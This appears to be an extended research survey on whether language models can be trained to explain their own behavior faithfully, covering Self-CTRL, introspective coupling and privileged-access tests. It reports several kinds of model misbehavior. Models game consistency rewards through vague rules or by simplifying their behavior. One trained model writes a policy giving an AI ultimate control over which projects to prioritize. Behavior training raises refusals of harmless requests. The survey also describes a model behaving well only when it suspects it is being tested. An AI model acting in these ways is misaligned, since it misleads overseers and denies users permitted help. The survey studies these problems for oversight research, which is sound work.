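### What would settle the matter

The most useful next experiment would reward explanations for improving predictions about unplanted causes. Researchers could train one copy of a model to imitate CHIVE reports and another to write explanations that help a strong simulator make those predictions. They would use some of the edits from each investigation to reward the second copy and the rest to test both copies. They could also run the experiments that each explanation describes and count how many turn out as stated, which would measure false details without relying on a simulator.

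If the second copy helps several strong simulators and describes its experiments more accurately, a causal reward can fix a problem that imitation created. If its reward rises while the experiments it describes keep failing, the explainer is exploiting the simulator. The explainer might also become vague and describe no experiments, so researchers should report how many testable statements each explanation makes.

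A second experiment would test causes outside the prompt. Researchers could fine-tune a model to have a hidden habit, or add a concept to its activations while it answers. They would know the cause, even though no prompt edit would reveal it. They would then have an explainer trained only on prompt edits explain the model's answers. An explainer that has learned a general skill should name the hidden cause when it is present and not otherwise. If it cites a conspicuous phrase in the prompt instead, it has probably learned to look for causes only where its training put them. A failure would be more informative than a success, because hidden habits created by fine-tuning tend to be unusually easy to detect.

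## Does training change the explanation or the behavior it describes?

A model's explanations and behavior come from the same parameters, so training them to agree can change either one. Suppose a loan model's explanations cite only income, but its decisions also depend on the applicant's postcode. Training could add the postcode to the explanations or remove its effect on the decisions, and either change would make them match. But if training changes the decisions, the explanations would be true only of new ones, and would still mislead an auditor who wants to know why the model rejected someone last year.

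### One score with two gradients

Self-CTRL, the method from Pres and colleagues, lets the developer choose which side to train. The model responds to a request $x$ with behavior $y$. In a separate context, it answers a question $q$ about how it handles such requests, which gives the explanation $e$. The model samples the two independently, so the log probability of the pair is a sum, and the gradient of the loss has two terms:

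$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\left[\phi(e,y)\left(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(e\mid q)\right)\right].$$

Behavior training uses only the first term, which changes the behavior, explanation training uses only the second, which changes the explanation, and mixed training uses both. For each update, the model samples several candidates for the side being trained (behavior or explanation), and the score $\phi$ compares them with the model's most probable output on the other side.

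Dropping a term from the training update doesn't guarantee that the behavior stays fixed, because training the explanations can also change parameters that produce the behavior. Pres and colleagues therefore save outputs from the original model and penalize the trained model for making them less probable.

The biased coins show what could happen without this protection. If a model says that a coin lands heads with probability $b$, and its own flips land heads a fraction $r$ of the time, the average score per flip is

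$$r\log b+(1-r)\log(1-b)=-H(r)-\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,b).$$

Here $H(r)$ is the entropy of the flips, a measure of their unpredictability, and the KL term measures how far the stated probability is from the actual one. A better explanation reduces the KL term, but the model can also raise its score by making its flips more predictable. If it states a 60% chance of heads and flips heads 60% of the time, its explanation is perfect and scores −0.67. Behavior training would push it to flip only heads, which raises the score to −0.51 but makes the explanation false. If explanation training then moved the stated probability to 100%, the score would reach its maximum of zero. The explanation would be accurate again, but the model would no longer simulate the coin.

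For the coins, Pres and colleagues used only explanation training, with a penalty on drift. They had chosen each coin's bias and generated the training flips from it, so they could also compare the explanations with biases that training couldn't alter. On the ten held-out coins, $R^2$ against the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, but that increase could have come from changes in the flips. Agreement with the chosen biases reached 0.63. On the 40 coins used in training, agreement with the chosen biases rose from −0.40, worse than stating the average bias for every coin, to 0.60, so the explanations clearly improved.

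### Rules that describe refusals

In a second experiment, Llama 3.1 8B stated rules for ten kinds of request, such as those involving stereotypes or privacy. Each rule had to cover what the model would write, what it would refuse to write, and under what conditions. Language model jurors then judged whether the model's responses followed its rules.

Pres and colleagues tested the rules with an outside auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one test, Gemini read a rule and wrote requests that the model would refuse or answer if the rule were accurate. In the other, Gemini predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the rule. The table shows how often the model refused requests that it was expected to refuse under its rule, and the normalized simulatability gain on the borderline requests.

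| Training | Refused as the rule predicted | Normalized simulatability gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | −9% |
| Explanations only | 92% | 81% |
| Explanations and behavior | 91% | 66% |
| Behavior only | 62% | −29% |

The increase from 36% to 92% overstates the improvement somewhat, because Gemini wrote different requests for each rule. In one example, the untrained model's rule prohibited promoting discrimination, but the model agreed to check applicants' personal statements for signs that minority candidates might struggle with a university's "traditional values". After explanation training, the model still agreed, but its rule now prohibited only things like suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the home addresses of public figures. Requests based on the new rule would be much easier to refuse.

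The borderline requests don't have this problem, because they were the same for every model. Gemini predicted about 73% of the responses correctly without a rule, so a gain of 81% implies about 95% with one. The new rules correctly described the model as more permissive than the old rules had.

Some of the new rules still contained very little about their subject. When asked about requests concerning its own capabilities and human control over AI, the trained model produced the rule that it would not explain credit card hacking or suicide methods. It then wrote a company policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritize. All eight jurors judged that the policy followed the rule, although they had been instructed to reject rules on a different topic. The explainer seems to have learned that a rule against extreme acts is hard to break.

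### Keeping vague rules from winning

Early versions of the training often produced one general principle for every kind of request, such as "be safe", which almost any response can fit under some interpretation. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues grouped the requests into categories with little overlap and asked for concrete criteria. They also used eight jurors with conflicting moral outlooks, four based on ethical theories such as utilitarianism and four that rejected those theories. Jurors this different should reach the same verdict if a rule is precise, but not if it is vague.

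A model could also match its behavior to its explanation by stating that it would refuse every request and then refusing them all. When training behavior, Pres and colleagues therefore added a reward for engaging with requests that the rule didn't forbid, while continuing ordinary instruction training.

These measures don't fully replace the coin score's protection against uninformative answers. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a model that predicts 50% scores −0.69 per flip on average, while one that predicts 90% scores −0.33. The jury only judges whether a response complies with a rule, so a rule vague enough to allow any response would get a perfect score. Pres and colleagues tried asking jurors how likely each response was under the rule, but the answers varied too little to train on. They consider this the biggest limitation of their setup.

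The problem was worse for Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly all the training requests. The jurors were almost unanimous from the start, and nothing tested the parts of the rules about refusing. The consistency score rose, but the rules barely helped Gemini predict the model's behavior. Training data for this method needs both requests the model complies with and requests it refuses.

### When moved behavior is a gain

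Behavior training made Llama safer. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, compared with 3.5% after mixed training. Users benefit when a model starts to follow its stated rule, if the rule is good. In the admissions example, the trained model refused to judge candidates by their cultural background.

The training also made the model refuse 10% of harmless requests from real users, up from 1%. Pres and colleagues describe this as a small shift, but many users would notice it. It is also unclear how much the stated rules contributed to the improvement. A comparison model, trained on a judge's opinion of its responses and never shown a rule, refused forbidden requests slightly more reliably than the behavior-trained model did.

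The explanations became less useful to Gemini after behavior training. Gemini's accuracy without a rule rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, because the model had moved toward the cautious behavior that anyone would expect. Giving Gemini the rule then made its predictions worse. An increase in agreement therefore doesn't always mean better self-explanation.

A change in behavior counts as gaming when the model changes to fit the description and nobody wanted the change. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". Its behavior would be very easy to explain, but it would refuse history questions that contain the word and answer dangerous questions that avoid it. They warn that consistency training may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

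There is some evidence that training for self-prediction simplifies networks even without a reward for good explanations. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (Premakumar et al., 2024) reports that classification networks trained to predict their own internal states became simpler and easier to model, and that the effect grew with the weight placed on self-prediction. Simpler networks sometimes generalize better, but simplification also means that a rising self-prediction score partly reflects the network becoming simpler.

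The developer has to judge the new behavior on its own merits to tell whether the model has improved or is only gaming the objective. If a bank wants its loan model to ignore postcodes, training the model to ignore them is an improvement. If the model starts rejecting everyone below one income threshold because that rule is easy to state, training has made it easier to explain but may have made it worse at predicting who will repay, in which case the change is a loss.

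### Explanations that follow changed behavior

Behavior can also drift when nobody intends to train it. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that a model trained on explanations of its old behavior often doesn't keep giving them after the behavior has changed.

They mainly used Qwen3-8B and trained it to say how its answer would change if a cue were removed, in a fixed form such as "The response would change to B". They measured the correct explanations once, on the original model, and never updated them. To limit drift, they minimized

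$$-\log p_\theta(e\mid q)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\right),$$

averaged over the training data, where $p_0$ is the original model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The model's behavior drifted during training despite the penalty. On exam questions with a planted hint, its answers with and without the hint both matched the original model's only about 86% of the time. Guo and colleagues then tested cases where the old and new behavior called for different explanations. The model's explanation fit its new behavior in 79% of these cases on the exam questions, 82% on moral disputes from Reddit, and 63% on requests that the model might refuse depending on the user's stated role. They call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty, the behavior drifted much further, and the explanations fit the original model better than the current one.

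The trained model was right about its own behavior about 88% of the time, and this doesn't seem to be because the behavior had become easier to explain. When Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the trained model's behavior on the exam questions, the copy was right 78.5% of the time, exactly as often as the trained model was right about the original.

A match between an explanation and new behavior doesn't show which one followed the other, since the behavior could have moved toward a mistaken explanation. To test this, Guo and colleagues added nonsense science questions, such as one about the "Lomar schema" for classifying crystals. They trained the model on answers to these questions but not on explanations, so if the two matched, the explanations must have followed the behavior. The model then explained its behavior correctly on 90.5% of these questions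 and on 79.8% of new ones. A model trained only on the original exam explanations did no better than chance at explaining this behavior.

Guo and colleagues also mixed in more realistic training data, including warm, empathetic replies of a kind known to make models more sycophantic. In all four combinations they tried, the model's explanations fit its changed behavior better than they fit the original model's behavior.

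### When the coupling fails

It is less clear when developers can rely on this. Guo and colleagues propose that coupling requires the training explanations to agree with the model's current behavior often enough. When they controlled the agreement rate directly, coupling appeared at 70% or more and disappeared at 60% or less.

Their other results don't fit this threshold well. When they replaced all of Qwen's explanations with ones measured on Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time, coupling still appeared. Explanation accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Llama's explanations may be less disruptive than the random wrong ones in the threshold experiment because Llama responds to hints in its own consistent way. The threshold experiment also used a higher learning rate. Raising the learning rate made behavior drift further but strengthened the coupling, which Guo and colleagues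 acknowledge as another conflict.

The training method also matters. Many developers save computation by training a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, and leaving the original parameters unchanged. On the exam questions, Guo and colleagues found no coupling with adapters of rank 80 or below (the rank sets an adapter's size). Pres and colleagues used rank 16 and Hase and Potts used rank 32, though on different tasks, so explanations in those experiments might not stay accurate if the models' behavior drifted.

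Karvonen and colleagues point out that this kind of training also involves one known cue and one predefined behavior. A model that can update a sentence about a hint might not update a general account of how it makes decisions.

### Comparing the safeguards

The strictest safeguard is a frozen target model. The developer trains a separate copy as the explainer and scores it only against the frozen model, so the behavior being explained can't change to fit the explanations. But if the explainer's own behavior drifts from the frozen model's, introspective coupling may cause its explanations to follow its own behavior instead. On the exam questions, the explanations followed the explainer's behavior in 79% of the cases where the two models differed. Coupling helps if the trained model also answers users, but makes explanations worse if the frozen model does. The developer should therefore check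 the explainer specifically on inputs where the two models behave differently.

A KL penalty on drift from the original model allows one model to both answer and explain, but it can miss small changes that matter. If the original model gives answer A a probability of 51% and training lowers this to 49%, the most likely answer changes, yet the penalty is only 0.0008. The penalty is much larger, 0.14, if the probability falls from 95% to 75%, even though A is still the most likely answer. Cues tend to change answers in close cases like the first. The penalty also covers only the prompts the developer includes, and a strong penalty would block improvements in behavior along with unwanted changes.

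The third safeguard is to report how often interventions still change the model's answers. If a cue changed 35% of answers before training and 5% afterward, the model has mostly stopped using it, and an explainer that rarely mentions it may be accurate without having learned to detect its influence. Hase and Potts track this rate because their reward can affect it. Most of the cases they weight most heavily are ones where the cue changed the answer, so setting that weight too high also teaches the model to follow cues. With a lower weight, explanations can improve while the cues' influence falls.

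An unchanged rate can still hide a change in behavior, because a cue could affect 35% of questions before and after training but not the same questions. The developer should compare individual questions and score explanations against both versions of the behavior. Let $A_{ij}$ be the accuracy of explanations from model $i$ about the behavior of model $j$, where 0 is the original model and 1 is the trained one. The total improvement is then

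$$A_{11}-A_{00}=(A_{10}-A_{00})+(A_{11}-A_{10}).$$

The first difference, $A_{10} - A_{00}$, is how much better the new explanations describe the old behavior, so a change in behavior can't produce it. The second, $A_{11} - A_{10}$, is how much more accurate the new explanations are on the new behavior than on the old. In Guo and colleagues' exam experiment, $A_{00}$ was at most 18%, $A_{10}$ was 78.5% and $A_{11}$ was about 88%. At least 60 of the 70 points gained therefore came from better explanations, although part of that was probably from learning the required format. Hase and Potts make a related check with their outcome-only simulator, whose accuracy rose on two datasets as the answers became easier to predict.

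These safeguards work best together. Even a developer who trains a single model with a penalty can easily keep a frozen copy of the original, which makes the four-way comparison possible at any point.

### What would settle the matter

Researchers could start by training a model to follow a rule that is useful but awkward to describe, so that they know the rule, as with the coins. For example, a loan model could weigh income differently in each postcode. They would train four versions on the same explanation score: a separate explainer with a frozen target, a single model with a drift penalty, a single model without one, and a single model rewarded for changing its behavior. Throughout training, they would calculate the four accuracies above, test how well the model predicts repayment, and measure how often changing the postcode still changes its decisions.

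If the single model learns to explain the original rule about as well as the separate explainer does, and its decisions stay as good, developers can train one model to both decide and explain. If agreement rises while postcodes lose their effect and repayment predictions get worse, training has increased the reward by simplifying how the model decides. The penalty would be worth using if it prevents this simplification and still allows explanations to improve.

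After explanation training ends, the researchers should train every version on new loan decisions that change the rule, without adding any explanations. Guo and colleagues did their extra training at the same time as the explanation training, so it remains unknown whether explanations would still match the model's behavior after later changes. If they stopped matching, a developer would need new interventions and another round of explanation training each time they updated a deployed model.

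## Does predicting behavior amount to describing the computation?

An explanation can predict every answer that a developer checks and still be wrong about how the model reached them. Suppose a loan model might use either of two rules. The limits rule approves anyone who earns at least $30,000 and owes at most $10,000. The difference rule approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least $20,000. The developer starts with an applicant who earns $35,000 and owes $5,000, then tests a lower income, a higher debt, and both changes together.

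| Income | Debt | Did the developer test it? | Limits rule | Difference rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | $5,000 | Yes | Approve | Approve |
| $20,000 | $5,000 | Yes | Decline | Decline |
| $35,000 | $20,000 | Yes | Decline | Decline |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | Yes | Decline | Decline |
| $60,000 | $20,000 | No | Decline | Approve |

An explanation that states the wrong rule gets a perfect score on all four tests, but it would mislead an applicant who owes $20,000 and asks whether earning more would help.

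More tests would separate these two rules, but other rules could still fit. If a yes-or-no model accepts $N$ possible inputs and the developer has tested $n$ of them, then

$$2^{N-n}$$

different rules agree with every result. Even if only ten inputs remain untested, that leaves 1,024 rules. Most of them are needlessly complicated, so a preference for simple explanations helps, but a trained network doesn't have to follow the simplest rule.

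Some differences in computation would never show up in the outputs, as in the earlier example of adding digits to check whether a number is divisible by nine. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limit in their work on CHIVE. They treat an explanation as a claim about behavior that experiments can test, not as an account of the internal computation.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

Cheah and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness (whether an explanation reflects how the model decided) from causal faithfulness (whether the answer depends on the reasoning the model wrote). The names are a little confusing, because most of the causal rewards described so far are meant to improve explanatory faithfulness.

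An explanation that influences an answer doesn't necessarily describe what caused it, or vice versa. An explanation written after an answer can't have caused it but can still be true. Conversely, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for option B that then determines its answer. Editing the argument would change the answer, so the reasoning is causally faithful, yet it never mentions the professor.

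FRODO, an earlier method from *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024), trains for causal faithfulness. According to Cheah and colleagues, it has two modules. One learns, through direct preference optimization, to prefer valid reasoning over reasoning with deliberate errors or irrelevant content. The other learns to answer, with a loss that makes its answer depend on the reasoning it receives. On a set of math problems, FRODO outperformed ordinary supervised fine-tuning by an average of 3.75%. This kind of training changes how a model reaches its answers, but even if it works perfectly, it doesn't reveal how the model reached them before training.

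### Predicting the results of internal interventions

Li and colleagues, who also trained explainers to describe features, tested whether explainers can learn to predict what happens when researchers change a model's internals. They used activation patching, which runs the target model on one prompt but replaces an internal activation with the corresponding one from another prompt. For "Paris is the capital of", the model answers "France". With an activation from "Rome is the capital of" patched in, the answer might change to "Italy" or stay the same. If $h_{\ell,t}(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ for prompt $x$, and $x'$ is the other prompt, the comparison is between

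$$M(x)\quad\text{and}\quad M\left(x;\,h_{\ell,t}(x)\leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x')\right).$$

They patched a quarter of the layers at a time. The explainer received the prompt, the location of the patch and the inserted activation, averaged over those layers. It then had to write whether the output would change, and to what. The loss was

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E_q\left[\log p_\theta(e_q\mid q)\right],$$

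where $q$ describes an intervention and $e_q$ is a sentence that states its measured result.

In a second task, input ablation, they added a line such as "Hint: A" to an exam question, with the option chosen at random. The explainer had to predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and to what. In each task, the output changed in about half of the cases. The table shows results with Qwen3-8B as the target. An exact match requires both parts of the prediction to be right, and the F1 score measures how well the explainer distinguishes changes from non-changes.

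| Explainer | Patching, exact match | Patching, F1 | Hint removal, exact match | Hint removal, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 80.2 | 83.4 | 87.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1 | 73.9 | 58.1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 8.9 | 44.4 |

Patching can reveal more than prompt edits because it shows where in the network a piece of information matters. But the explainer still predicts only an output, not the steps that lead to it. It might do well by learning a general pattern, such as that replacing a city's activation in early layers usually changes the country. Llama's 54.1% shows how much another model can learn from the same training data.

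Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each task, so these results don't show that learning one task helps with another. Their feature explainers, trained only on single features, did transfer to a new kind of input, the difference between two prompts' activations. Llama scored 32.0 on its own activations, compared with 12.3 for Qwen and 18.5 for reusing the label of the most similar training feature.

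### The privileged-access test

Qwen's lead over Llama in the table is evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that other models lack. To test for this, researchers train the target model and a different model on the same data about the target. If both rely only on the data, neither should have a consistent advantage. Researchers should also repeat the test with the other model as the target, in case one model is a better learner.

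Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced this version of the test in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict simple properties of their answers, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, without reasoning in writing first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was correct 31.8% of the time. When the models predicted GPT-4o's behavior instead, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35%.

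The advantage disappeared when the task was to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would change a model's answer. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Later papers cite the study for opposite conclusions, each correctly describing a different experiment. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, cite it as evidence that models have a privileged ability to predict themselves, while Karvonen and colleagues cite it as finding no such ability with hints.

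Karvonen and colleagues ran the test on CHIVE's claims about prompt edits. They trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 23,944 examples about each of the two models. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

Other recent results are mostly negative too. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve models' predictions about their own behavior in three model families, but didn't find consistent evidence that the gains came from privileged access. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their own past behavior and predicted what they would do next. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted their behavior better from the same records (a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19), though it may simply be better at reading records than some of those models.

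Mayne and colleagues found the small advantage for models' own explanations even in Gemma 3, which does no separate reasoning before it answers. Access to a private reasoning trace therefore can't fully explain the advantage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

### Why the results might conflict

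Li and colleagues used the same models as Karvonen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of models can't explain why their findings conflict. Differences in the tasks or the training probably explain it.

A likely factor is whether a model can work out its own answer while making the prediction. Binder and colleagues suggest that models predict themselves by self-simulation, computing the answer internally and then reading off the property they were asked about. In the hint task, Qwen only has to give the single-letter answer it would choose if the hint weren't there, while Llama has to learn where Qwen's answers differ from its own. CHIVE's claims concern behavior in longer responses, and each label depends on how often that behavior occurs across many samples. A model probably can't simulate all those samples before it answers "Yes" or "No". Similarly, Binder and colleagues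 found that models couldn't beat a simple baseline at predicting the sentiment of a movie review they would write.

Self-simulation doesn't explain all the results, because Binder and colleagues found no advantage on hints while Li and colleagues found a large one. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a more varied task may need more data because both models must learn the target's general habits before private information helps. For feature descriptions, though, self-explanation helped most when data was scarce. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on its own features and activations, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen.

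CHIVE also leaves less room for private information to give an advantage. Its predictors read the target's full response, and Opus, which had no training on either target, did about as well as the trained models. Most of the useful evidence may therefore be in the transcript.

The training method might also matter. Karvonen and colleagues trained adapters instead of all the models' parameters, although Li and colleagues found that an adapter worked as well as full training for describing features. Drift in the target's behavior seems an unlikely cause, because a penalty that kept Qwen's behavior almost unchanged didn't improve its predictions about CHIVE claims.

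Even where an advantage exists, it may come from similarity rather than self-knowledge. A model that resembles the target can predict it fairly well by giving its own answer. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) therefore controls for how similar two models' internal predictions are. This matters because, in the feature results, Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the target Llama 3.1 8B, matched the reference labels as well as the target did (77.0 against 76.2).

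*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter test, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. If the third party can run the target, it can remove the hint and read the answer, which takes about as much computation as asking the target to predict that answer. Qwen's 83.4% would then not count as introspection. In the paper's experiments, models were no better at judging their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, than at judging other models'.

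Passing the privileged-access test wouldn't show that a model can describe its computation. A model that predicts its answer by simulating it may be unable to say how it arrived at that answer. An outsider with good tools might also describe the computation correctly without privileged access.

Guo and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a link between explanations and the model's internals. They patched activations between exam questions that had the same hint but different answers, and measured the effect on both the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 across layers and tokens. The correlation was only 0.527 in a model trained without the penalty on behavioral drift, whose explanations didn't follow its current behavior. These results suggest that the explanation and the answer use some of the same internal information. But part of the correlation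 may only reflect that both depend on reading the same question, and an explanation can share information with the computation without describing it.

### Implanted preferences

One way to check a model's account of its decisions is to give it preferences that researchers already know. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. For each agent, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, such as ceiling height. The agent preferred whichever option $o$ had the higher total

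$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i o_i,$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's normalized value on it. The models saw 50 choices per agent but never the weights.

The researchers estimated the weights each model used from its new choices. These estimates had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the implanted weights. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state their weights. They then trained the models to state the correct weights for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. The table shows correlations between the stated weights and those the models used.

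| Preferences and stage of training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted, stated by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Implanted, after learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Implanted, after training to state weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Natural, before training to state weights | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Natural, after training to state weights | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The implanted weights were random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense, and the original models' near-zero correlations confirm this. The gains on natural preferences, which concern agents the models had never seen, are encouraging because nobody implanted those weights. But common sense could help more there, since a model can guess that most people prefer a larger condo.

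Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. In learning to choose by certain weights, the models may also have learned to state those weights, without inspecting how they choose. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned from the same choices, but the researchers didn't compare how well each could state the other's weights, so the experiment doesn't test for privileged access.

The weights summarize behavior. Doubling all five would leave every choice the same, and a network could make those choices without calculating a weighted sum, perhaps by comparing the options with remembered examples. The study is good evidence that models can learn to state a compact rule that fits their decisions, but it doesn't show that they can report how they carry out the rule.

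### Is prediction enough for oversight?

Advocates of behavioral scores can reply that this distinction rarely matters in practice. People who oversee a model want to know what it will do, and if two mechanisms always lead to the same behavior, it matters little which one the model uses. For example, an applicant who asks whether a higher income would help their application needs a correct prediction rather than a description of the network.

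This reply works only when the tests resemble the situations that matter. In the earlier example, a model avoids causing harm because it suspects it is being tested. It would behave the same as a model that avoids harm for other reasons in every test that looks like a test, but it could behave very differently in real use. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for such unspoken suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, and that nobody knows the right answer in these cases. They regard their own benchmark as a proxy for such cases. A tool that fails on the benchmark probably deserves less trust on harder questions, but success is informative only to the extent that the benchmark and those questions involve similar causes.

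Predicting behavior is also not enough when a developer wants to change a model's internals. Two loan models might use postcodes in the same way, but one might store that information in a few components while the other spreads it across the network. The same explanation would predict both models' decisions, but removing their reliance on postcodes would require different edits.

### Testing explainers on known mechanisms

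Researchers could build pairs of small models that give identical answers to every possible input but compute them differently. In the loan example, one model could subtract debt from income, and the other could look up the answer in a memorized table. They would confirm the difference by patching the activation that represents income minus debt, which should change only the first model's answers.

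Researchers would then train explainers on the effects of prompt edits, the results of patching, or both, and ask the explainers which method new models use. An outsider that sees only behavior can't do better than chance, because the two kinds of model behave identically. If explainers trained only on prompt edits could identify their own method, that would be strong evidence that behavioral training can teach a model to report its computation. If only the explainers trained on patching succeeded, developers would need to include internal interventions in the reward to get explanations of the mechanism.

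To resolve the conflict over privileged access, researchers could repeat the hint and CHIVE comparisons with the same training method and increasing amounts of data. They would also vary the length of the target's answers and add a close relative of the target as a third explainer. If the target's advantage shrinks as answers get longer, self-simulation is probably the cause. If the relative does just as well as the target, similarity explains the results better than self-knowledge does. If an advantage on CHIVE claims appears only with much more data, the current negative result may mean that the models had too little training data.
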